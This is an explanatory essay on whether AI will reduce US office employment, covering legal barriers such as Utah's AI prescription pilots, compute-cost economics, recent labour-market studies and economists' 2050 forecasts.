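The history of telephone operators shows that a job can last long after the technology to automate it is invented, but that the delay may not save it. Operators once made up more than half of the workforce at the US telephone company AT&T. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, and automation was not complete until nearly a century after the invention. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the links between switching calls and nearly everything else the company did.

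Office AI may spread faster, because it can use the email, files and software people already use, while AT&T had to install new switches. For someone choosing a career, the main question is whether AI will learn the remaining tasks before the training pays off. A US radiologist needs at least nine years of training after college, so a student who ignored Hinton's advice in 2016 is only now entering the profession, which is short of staff. A student who starts in 2026 will qualify around 2035. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI could master all desk work well before then, but the expert panel's answers imply that this is unlikely.

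## Would any non-physical jobs remain if AI could do all of them?

Some would remain, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of today's number. Under partial automation, people can keep office jobs because AI can't do some of the tasks. If AI could do every non-physical task, employers would need another reason to pay a person. Customers might prefer a person, the law might require one, AI might cost more, or the employer might be slow to change. High costs and slow employers can only delay automation, but customer preferences and laws could limit it permanently.

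### When customers want a person

The definition of HLMI leaves out work such as jury service, for which being human is an advantage in itself. The point of a jury is that other citizens reach the verdict, even if a machine might weigh the evidence better than any juror.

The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, makes the best case that there will be a lot of work like this. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a person provides them. He includes education, care, therapy and hospitality, which together with similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the US. One of his examples is Starbucks, which increasingly automated its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

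Imas expects demand for such work to grow as AI makes people richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, partly because people can eat only so much and spend extra income on other things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom he cites, attribute over three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Imas predicts a similar shift from things that AI makes cheaply to things that only people can provide.

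He and a colleague also had people bid for art prints to test whether buyers care who made a product. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21% to the value of one by AI. This is good evidence about art, but much office work, such as preparing tax returns, isn't valued for being unique.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about a much wider range of work. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first with AI's current abilities in mind and then imagining AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. They considered AI morally unacceptable, however well it performed, in only 12% of occupations.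 *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports repugnance scores on a seven-point scale, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, 5.62 for administrative law judges and 2.17 for file clerks.

The 23,570 ratings average about 25 per occupation, too few for the exact order to mean much. A bigger problem is that respondents said what they would support, which may differ from what they would buy. Someone who finds AI therapy repugnant might still use it if the alternative is a month's wait. Even if most people never used it, a willing minority could give AI a large share of the market.

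Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knows them perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. In his view, enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch". This is persuasive for therapy, because patients mainly want to get better, but less so for clergy, jurors and elected representatives, whose authority comes from who they are rather than from how well they do tasks such as writing speeches.

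Teaching is harder to classify. Schools have always employed people because nothing else could teach a class, so history can't show whether parents want a human teacher or just a good education. Young children also need an adult in the room. AI might give the lessons while a less qualified, lower-paid adult keeps order, which would be a mostly physical job.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls goods that require a person "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*. In a reply to Imas, he points out that the rich seem to have spent more on these goods than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, because inventors keep creating other things to buy. On Patel's podcast, Trammell imagined a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that people with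 all the horses and yogurt they want would spend the rest of their money on singers.

Trammell is right that the habits of today's billionaires are a poor guide to spending in a world full of new products. But his argument is about the share of spending that goes to human work, and a small share of a huge economy can employ a lot of people. Wages are about 60% of the economy today, so if the economy grew a hundredfold and wages fell to 0.6% of it, total pay would stay the same.

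### Where the law requires a person

A law that reserves a task for licensed people can keep them employed however good AI becomes, but legislators can change the law, as Utah's have begun to do. In 2024 the state's legislature created an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the office allowed the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions with AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression.

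In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the scheme immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and complained that it had learned of the scheme only after the system went live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still approving every renewal at that stage, and notes that the board has only an advisory role.

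In October Utah went further and let AI write new prescriptions. In the pilot, adults with acne can get topical treatments through an app from Nolla Health (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot loosens physician review in three stages.

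| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients, until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample once a week |

A doctor is involved at every stage but has less and less to do. If checking a prescription takes two minutes, checking 10,000 takes 333 hours and checking a 5% sample takes 17. A rule requiring human oversight can therefore remain in force while 95% of the paid work disappears.

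Acne cream is an easy place to start because the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, but even one disagreement in 25 could be too many for heart medication. Federal law may also be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the app might count as a medical device that needs federal approval. Utah has shown how a state can ease legal restrictions in steps, but it's still unclear whether they will be lifted for most of medicine.

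Responsibility when things go wrong doesn't have to fall on the person who does the work, or even on a person, though the need for somebody to take it is a common argument for keeping professionals. A company can pay damages and buy insurance, and Utah can cancel a company's pilot programme much as a state can revoke a doctor's licence.

How long a legal barrier lasts probably depends on its purpose. Licensing laws exist mainly to protect the public from bad work, so they become hard to defend once AI makes fewer mistakes than licensed people. Professional bodies may still delay the change, though Utah's medical board failed to. Better AI does not weaken the right to a jury, which has a different purpose, but laws of this kind protect very few jobs.

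### When AI costs more than a person

AI that can do every job might still be too expensive to use for all of them. Suppose an hour of computing on a group of chips can produce either research worth $1,000 or a set of accounts worth $40 to a client. A person could do the same accounts in an hour. The chips' owner would earn $960 less by doing the accounts, so the owner uses the chips for research and the client hires an accountant for up to $40. The accountant has a job because of what economists call comparative advantage, despite being worse than AI at both research and accounting.

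As companies build more chips, they run out of $1,000 research projects and move on to less valuable work, and the price of an hour of computing falls. Once it reaches $1, a client has no reason to pay a person much more than $1 for the same accounts. In general,

highest possible wage = the smaller of (value of the work, cost of having AI do it)

The accountant can earn $40 an hour if computing costs $1,000 or $100 an hour. If computing costs $20 an hour, the accountant can earn at most $20, and if it costs $1, at most $1, which is far below the US minimum wage. Even a person willing to work for $1 an hour would probably not find a client, since explaining the job and checking the result would cost more than that.

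*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, accounts that cost $1,000 to automate today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two, and the accountant's wage would start to fall after about 15 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, the accountant's wage would start to fall in less than three years.

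An H100, a common AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago because, as Patel points out, better models can do more valuable work with it. If new uses for chips kept appearing fast enough, the rent could rise as quickly as AI became more efficient, and the accountant could keep earning $40. So far the rent has risen much more slowly than that. The 13-fold estimate is in dollars, so it already includes any increase in the price of chips.

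### Wages in an economy that runs on compute

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In his model, people and computers can both contribute to each kind of work:

work done = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. It is infinite for work that computers can't do. He defines AGI as making α finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He also assumes compute keeps growing without limit.

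Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work might include crafts, design, customer support and the work of judges. In the long run, computers do at least part of all bottleneck work. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

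Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all its workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and computers no longer depend on each other, because their contributions simply add up. Each worker earns A times the compute that would replace them, and labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not leave people with essential work that only they do. If people and machines each specialised, the amount of essential work done by people would stay fixed while everything else grew. That work would become so valuable that computers would take it on as well. In the same way, a giant country that trades with a tiny one ends up making both goods and setting their prices.

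His figures suggest that people could remain important for some time. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computers at a peak of about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match ten billion people, compute would have to grow by a factor of 100,000 to ten million, which would take roughly 10 to 15 years if it tripled every year. But AI may need far less compute than a brain to do an office job, in which case H would be smaller and labour's share would fall sooner.

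Employers may permanently leave some supplementary work to people, but only if people do it for less than it would cost to automate. This work would therefore pay badly. For example, if AI can handle a customer's call for five cents, nobody can earn more than five cents by answering it.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce what they produced before, so the economy would have to pay them at least that much to stay. Individual workers could still lose a great deal. An accountant who earns $1 an hour would be no poorer if everything she buys cost a fortieth of its old price, but housing prices probably wouldn't fall that far. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if people and computers compete for other scarce resources, which is a serious exception because people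 and data centres both need land and energy.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion about wages. They simulate four paths.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Gradual, never complete | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
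| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow | Collapse, then recover and grow |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in capital that makes the remaining human tasks more productive. If automation is too fast, workers crowd into the remaining tasks and wages fall, even if some tasks can never be automated. This differs from Restrepo's result, probably because workers in Restrepo's model can go back to their old way of life without capital, while workers in Korinek and Suh's model need capital that can now earn more elsewhere.

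The "bout of automation" scenario most closely matches AI that masters desk work while robots lag behind. Wages recover in that scenario because some tasks still need people and investment eventually makes labour scarce again. But those tasks would be physical, so the recovery in wages wouldn't bring back office workers' old jobs.

### How quickly employers would switch

Employers could also keep people for years after it stopped making financial sense. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion with a legal example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law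 firms adopt the tool. Most of the recent progress has been invention. In slides of the same title, based on the same work, Narayanan writes of labour's role in a world with advanced AI that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue that competition makes full automation inevitable (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that companies and countries that rely on AI only as a tool will lose to those that automate completely. For example, a cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, but a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without employing anyone.

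Societies have held back some technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Governments have had less success restricting technologies with large, immediate benefits. In the 1990s, for example, the US tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years.

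These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will happen, but not necessarily soon, and they concede that governments may be able to delay it. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves have argued for later dates than most people in the AI industry. The two positions differ mainly on how much pressure competition would put on employers who wait to automate.

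That pressure depends on how much of the work is automated. Suppose wages make up 60% of a law firm's costs. A tool that saves a tenth of staff time reduces costs by 6%, and a rival without it can survive for years. AI that does all the work for almost nothing reduces costs by nearly 60%, so a new firm could charge less than half the usual fee. The slow spread of today's AI tools is therefore a poor guide to how quickly employers would adopt AI that can replace their whole staff.

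But competition only puts pressure on organizations whose customers can go elsewhere. No rival can undercut a tax office or a court, and many schools and hospitals face little competition. Governments could keep large numbers of office workers for decades, especially if dismissing them would lose votes. In private firms, a delay in automation may not protect workers' pay. Imas told Patel that the telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation found other work, but at lower pay.

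### How many jobs each reason could protect

If 8.8 million teachers make up about six of the 37 percentage points in Dingel and Neiman's US estimate, the country has roughly 54 million non-physical jobs, about one in six of them in teaching.

| Reason to employ a person | Delay or lasting limit | Non-physical jobs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want a person | Could last | Perhaps 6 to 10 million, mostly teachers |
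| The law reserves the role on principle | Could last | Very few, such as judges |
| The law protects the public from bad work | Delay | Most licensed jobs at first, then only those of people who check AI's work |
| AI costs more | Delay of perhaps one to three years | Any job that pays less than AI would cost |
| Employers are slow to change | Delay of years or decades | Nearly all at first, for longest in the public sector |

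The range for customers' preferences comes from two crude methods. In Friis and Riley's survey, 12% of occupations were off-limits to AI. If the same share of non-physical jobs were off-limits, about 6.5 million would remain. If instead all schoolteachers kept their jobs, along with about a million therapists, clergy and others, about 10 million would remain. Imas's figure of 50 million is not comparable, because much of the work he has in mind, such as nursing, childcare and hospitality, is physical.

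Checking AI's work would employ far fewer people than doing it. If the law still required a signature on every audit, but one accountant could sign off on the work ten do now, the country would need only 160,000 of its 1.6 million accountants and auditors.

The number of jobs that remain because customers prefer humans could grow if richer people bought more tutoring or therapy from humans, as Imas expects. But it also depends heavily on teaching. If parents came to accept AI teachers, the higher estimate would fall from 10 million to little more than one million.

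## Has AI reduced office employment so far?

Any effect of AI on office employment is too small to show in national totals. In US payroll records, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was higher in June 2026 than before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The main exception is people in their early twenties, whom employers have been hiring less often for these jobs. AI is probably part of the reason, but other changes since the pandemic could explain much of the decline.

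### What an exposure score measures

Most studies sort occupations by their "exposure" to AI, then compare employment in the more and less exposed ones. The usual score, called β, comes from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that speedup would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. For example, a job with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, has an exposure of 0.6.

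A job gets the maximum β score of 1 if AI halves the time needed for every task, even if every task still needs a person. So a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI could do 60% of the job. Whether an employer needs fewer people once AI speeds up the work depends on how much more work customers buy as the price falls, which β doesn't measure. It also doesn't account for laws and habits that keep people from using AI.

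In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that measures exposure partly by actual use. They count a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and they give full weight to use that automates the task and half weight to use that helps a person do it. Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, as measured by β, but Claude covered only 33% of it. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers had none. The score leaves out other companies' AI, so total use is presumably higher.

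Observed AI use is a better guide to where job losses might start, but it can't show that they will happen. Massenkoff and McCrory mention an earlier estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

### Fewer openings for people aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from ADP, which, according to Fortune, runs the payroll for roughly one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the August 2026 update of a study first published a year earlier. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and divides occupations into five groups by β.

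Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

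Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly changed.

The gap also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not the second. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people worked with Claude more. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because a general hiring slump wouldn't obviously follow that pattern.

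### What else could explain the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in several ways. For example, they employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for some of these differences and compared the most and least exposed groups again.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
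| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the link with education may itself be an effect of AI, since AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, but their data can't test this. Their stronger reply is that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

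The timing also makes it harder to attribute the employment gap to AI. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by late 2022 the more exposed occupations were back to about their earlier relative position. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found less hiring of early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's launch. Few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that quickly, and some of Tucker's adjusted trends may have begun before the launch. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

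Others blame the wider job market. *Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, points out that hiring is low across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. When employers hire less and existing staff stay in their jobs, people looking for a first job suffer most. That explains why young people are struggling, but not why they have done so much worse in occupations exposed to AI.

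Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Managers find it hard to train beginners who work from home, so they may prefer experienced people. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work removes only about 15% of the gap. Both results can be true, because the first concerns graduates' unemployment and the second compares occupations, but remote work seems unlikely to be the full explanation.

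Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Since ChatGPT's launch, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The result is only just statistically significant. Some of the people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or gone back to college.

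### Why other studies find almost nothing

The most precise null result comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to monthly government records. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people and workplaces that had adopted AI and those that hadn't. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. The result also held for early-career jobs.

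AI had changed what these people did at work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had added tasks such as checking AI's output and connecting it to other systems, and that some users had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. The study's main limitation is that its records end in December 2024. Chatbots could then answer questions and draft text but couldn't work unsupervised for hours, so the study provides little evidence about the agents that employers can buy now.

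The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies the whole US labour market. Its researchers explain in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. They found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. According to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), the mix of occupations looked similar to the early years of the personal computer and the internet. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that an update in June 2026 again found only a modest effect.

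Bookkeeping jobs declined over decades after personal computers arrived, so a slow start for AI doesn't rule out a large effect on office employment later.

The Yale result is also compatible with the ADP study. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those two groups is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1% of total employment. A change that small would barely alter the national mix of occupations, even if AI had caused all of it.

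Studies of industries and firms differ on whether AI has raised or lowered employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab contrasts Tucker's result with work by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, reports weaker demand for the most exposed roles but faster growth in total staff at firms that have adopted AI. Adoption may not have caused that growth, since expanding firms have more money to spend on new software.

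### Customer service

Customer service is one of the clearest cases of AI taking over part of an occupation's work. Customer service representatives rank second in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, behind programmers, because businesses increasingly connect Claude to their systems to handle the representatives' main tasks. Using AI this way is closer to replacing workers than having an employee ask a chatbot for help.

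SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses the ADP data to compare age groups within exposed occupations, including customer service. From late 2022, employment fell among young workers, as expected, but stayed fairly stable or kept growing among older ones. So far companies seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than closing their call centres. If this continued, customer service employment would shrink as older staff left, without many layoffs.

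### Unemployment and use of AI

Official unemployment figures show no crisis among office workers.

| Group | Unemployment rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All US workers | 4.0% | November 2026 |
| Graduates aged 25 and over | 2.5% | October 2026 |
| Recent graduates | 5.7% | First quarter of 2026 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026) gives the figure for older graduates, which was 3.1% in July. The series isn't seasonally adjusted, so the fall may mean little. Quartz (2026) gives the New York Fed's figure for recent graduates and adds that 41.5% of them had jobs that don't require a degree, slightly better than the 42.5% that the New York Fed reported for the end of 2025.

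There is no equally direct official figure for office work as a whole. The nearest substitute is the unemployment rate among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI, which Massenkoff and McCrory put at about 3%. It has hardly changed since 2022 relative to the rate among workers in jobs where Claude isn't used.

The national unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labour force. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that 178,000 people left while employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the rate can miss young people who never got a first job. But November's job losses show little sign of AI. The largest, 31,000 jobs, was in leisure and hospitality, where most work is physical.

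Nearly 50% of US workers use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. That figure includes people who only occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email, which doesn't allow an employer to cut a job. It doesn't show how many workers use AI every day, or how many have handed a task over to it completely.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the total. From January to November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, up 160% from the same period of 2025.

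Even if all of these were office jobs, they would amount to about a quarter of 1% of the country's roughly 54 million non-physical jobs. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, while AI became a more common explanation for layoffs.

The monthly figures are too erratic to measure automation. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October and about sixteen times as many in November, but AI can't have improved that much in a month. A single company may account for most of the jump. Procter & Gamble cited AI as one reason for its plan to have 20% to 30% fewer product-supply workers by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 of November's announced cuts, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's cuts may take years, and many of the jobs are presumably in factories and warehouses.

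Challenger also records the reasons employers give for layoffs without checking them. A company with falling sales may cite AI because it would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and other companies may cite AI when they are cutting jobs to pay for it. The count could also be too low, because a firm that stops hiring trainees has no layoffs to announce. The ADP data suggest that firms cut staff this way more often than through layoffs.

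### Slow adoption or a delayed shock?

The unemployment data up to early 2026 can rule out a very large shock, but not a modest one. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to unexposed workers. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is more than 400,000 people. Their method would probably miss the effect even if AI had caused every layoff that companies blamed on it this year and nobody affected had found another job. It would easily detect a recession confined to office workers in which unemployment in the most exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%.

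Small effects could mean that employers are slow to use AI that could already replace many of their staff. They could also mean that AI still can't do a few essential tasks in each job, in which case job losses might come abruptly once it can.

The firms that use AI most could help show whether the reason is slow adoption or tasks that AI can't yet do. If the reason is slow adoption, those firms should already need fewer office workers than similar firms to produce the same amount, and national job losses should grow roughly in step with adoption. If the reason is that AI can't yet do some tasks, those firms should employ about as many people as other firms until AI can do nearly everything in some occupation. They should then cut experienced staff as well as beginners.

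The evidence so far is mixed. The Danish study found no loss of hours even at workplaces that had invested heavily in AI, which suggests that the tools of 2024 couldn't replace whole jobs. But the gap among young Americans has widened steadily, as would be expected if employers were adopting AI gradually. Both findings are also consistent with AI changing office work without ever replacing most office workers.

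The best early warning of an abrupt change would be a rise in the number of experienced workers losing jobs exposed to AI at firms whose output wasn't falling, since output also falls in an ordinary recession. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, up to June 2026, fewer people in every age group were leaving their jobs, though they cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

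## What do economists and forecasters expect to happen to employment?

Most economists and forecasters expect only a small fall in US employment by 2035 and a somewhat larger one by 2050. Few expect office jobs to disappear, even when they assume that AI will outperform people at most tasks by 2030. Other forecasters think AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts can be right only if employers take a long time to use such AI, or if office workers still have work to do once employers use it.

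### What economists expect by 2050

The most detailed survey on this question, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its participants were 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They spent an average of eight hours giving probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 then forecasting the economy overall and under each scenario.

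The main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the moderate scenario's participation figure.

| Scenario | Probability | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
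|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | Almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 55.0% |

Karger and colleagues told participants to count an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. They also said that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use.

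Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected labor force participation to be 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. The other groups' forecasts were close to the economists'. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, superforecasters expected 54.6%, and the AI company staff and policy researchers together expected 54%.

Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labour force participation in the rapid scenario, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. From their starting point of 62% in February 2026, the participation rate falls by 7 points in the rapid scenario and 2.8 in the slow one, where ageing and other trends presumably cause most of the decline. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, or 11 million of the country's 270 million adults.

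This estimate counts only people who leave the labour force, so it omits any rise in unemployment. Economists expected unemployment in 2050 to be 6% in the rapid scenario and 5% in the slow one, and that difference adds roughly another million people to the loss. The choice of baseline changes the estimate more. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects participation to stay at about 62% until 2050. Measured against that projection, the loss in the rapid scenario would be about 19 million people.

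The economists were also very unsure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for the labour force participation rate in 2050 under the rapid scenario. The top of that range is close to today's rate, and the bottom would mean about 46 million fewer people in the labour force than at today's rate.

The economists' forecasts for office work were even less dramatic. In the rapid scenario, they expected white-collar (business and analytical) jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as today. Since the labour force would be smaller, the share of adults in these jobs would fall by about a seventh. Superforecasters expected a larger decline, to 16% of the labour force. Economists expected blue-collar work to shrink much faster, from 13% to 8%, and care and service work to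 grow from 46% to 57%.

The sample isn't ideal. Only 3% of the experts that Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names that included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for bias if people with unusual opinions about AI were more or less willing to take part.

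### Where the uncertainty comes from

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Participation in 2050 | GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 39.7% | 16.1% |
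| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The last two rows of the growth column add up to about 5%, nearly all of which is each economist's own uncertainty. This total is the best-known result, but a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* puts it at 5.2% and wrongly attributes it to disagreement about AI capabilities. Disagreement about the pace of AI contributes only 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts and 0.2% in participation forecasts. When economists disagree about future employment, they are almost always disagreeing about what capable AI would do to the economy.

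A date for AGI is therefore a poor basis for forecasting jobs. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their forecast for 2050 would fall only from 58.3% to 55%, and the range around it would still be more than 15 percentage points wide. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than participants in this survey had, but made similar economic forecasts.

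This doesn't prove that the pace of AI is unimportant. Disagreement about pace can affect people's job forecasts only if they think pace affects jobs, and these economists expected only a small effect. If they had expected a gap between scenarios ten times as large, the same disagreement about pace would have produced a hundred times as much variance, because this variance grows with the square of the gap.

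Participants may also have imagined different kinds of AI within the same scenario, which the calculation would count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because most people who departed from the scenario descriptions made the same change, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, that the disagreement is mainly about AI. He complains that two prominent academic forecasts, which put AI's contribution to growth at 0.06% and 1% a year, effectively assume that AI will stop improving. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that published estimates of the growth AI will add range from 0.1% to 30% a year. Cunningham's explanation probably works for many of these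 forecasts, because they make very different assumptions about AI, but it works less well for Karger and colleagues' economists, who were all given the same three scenarios.

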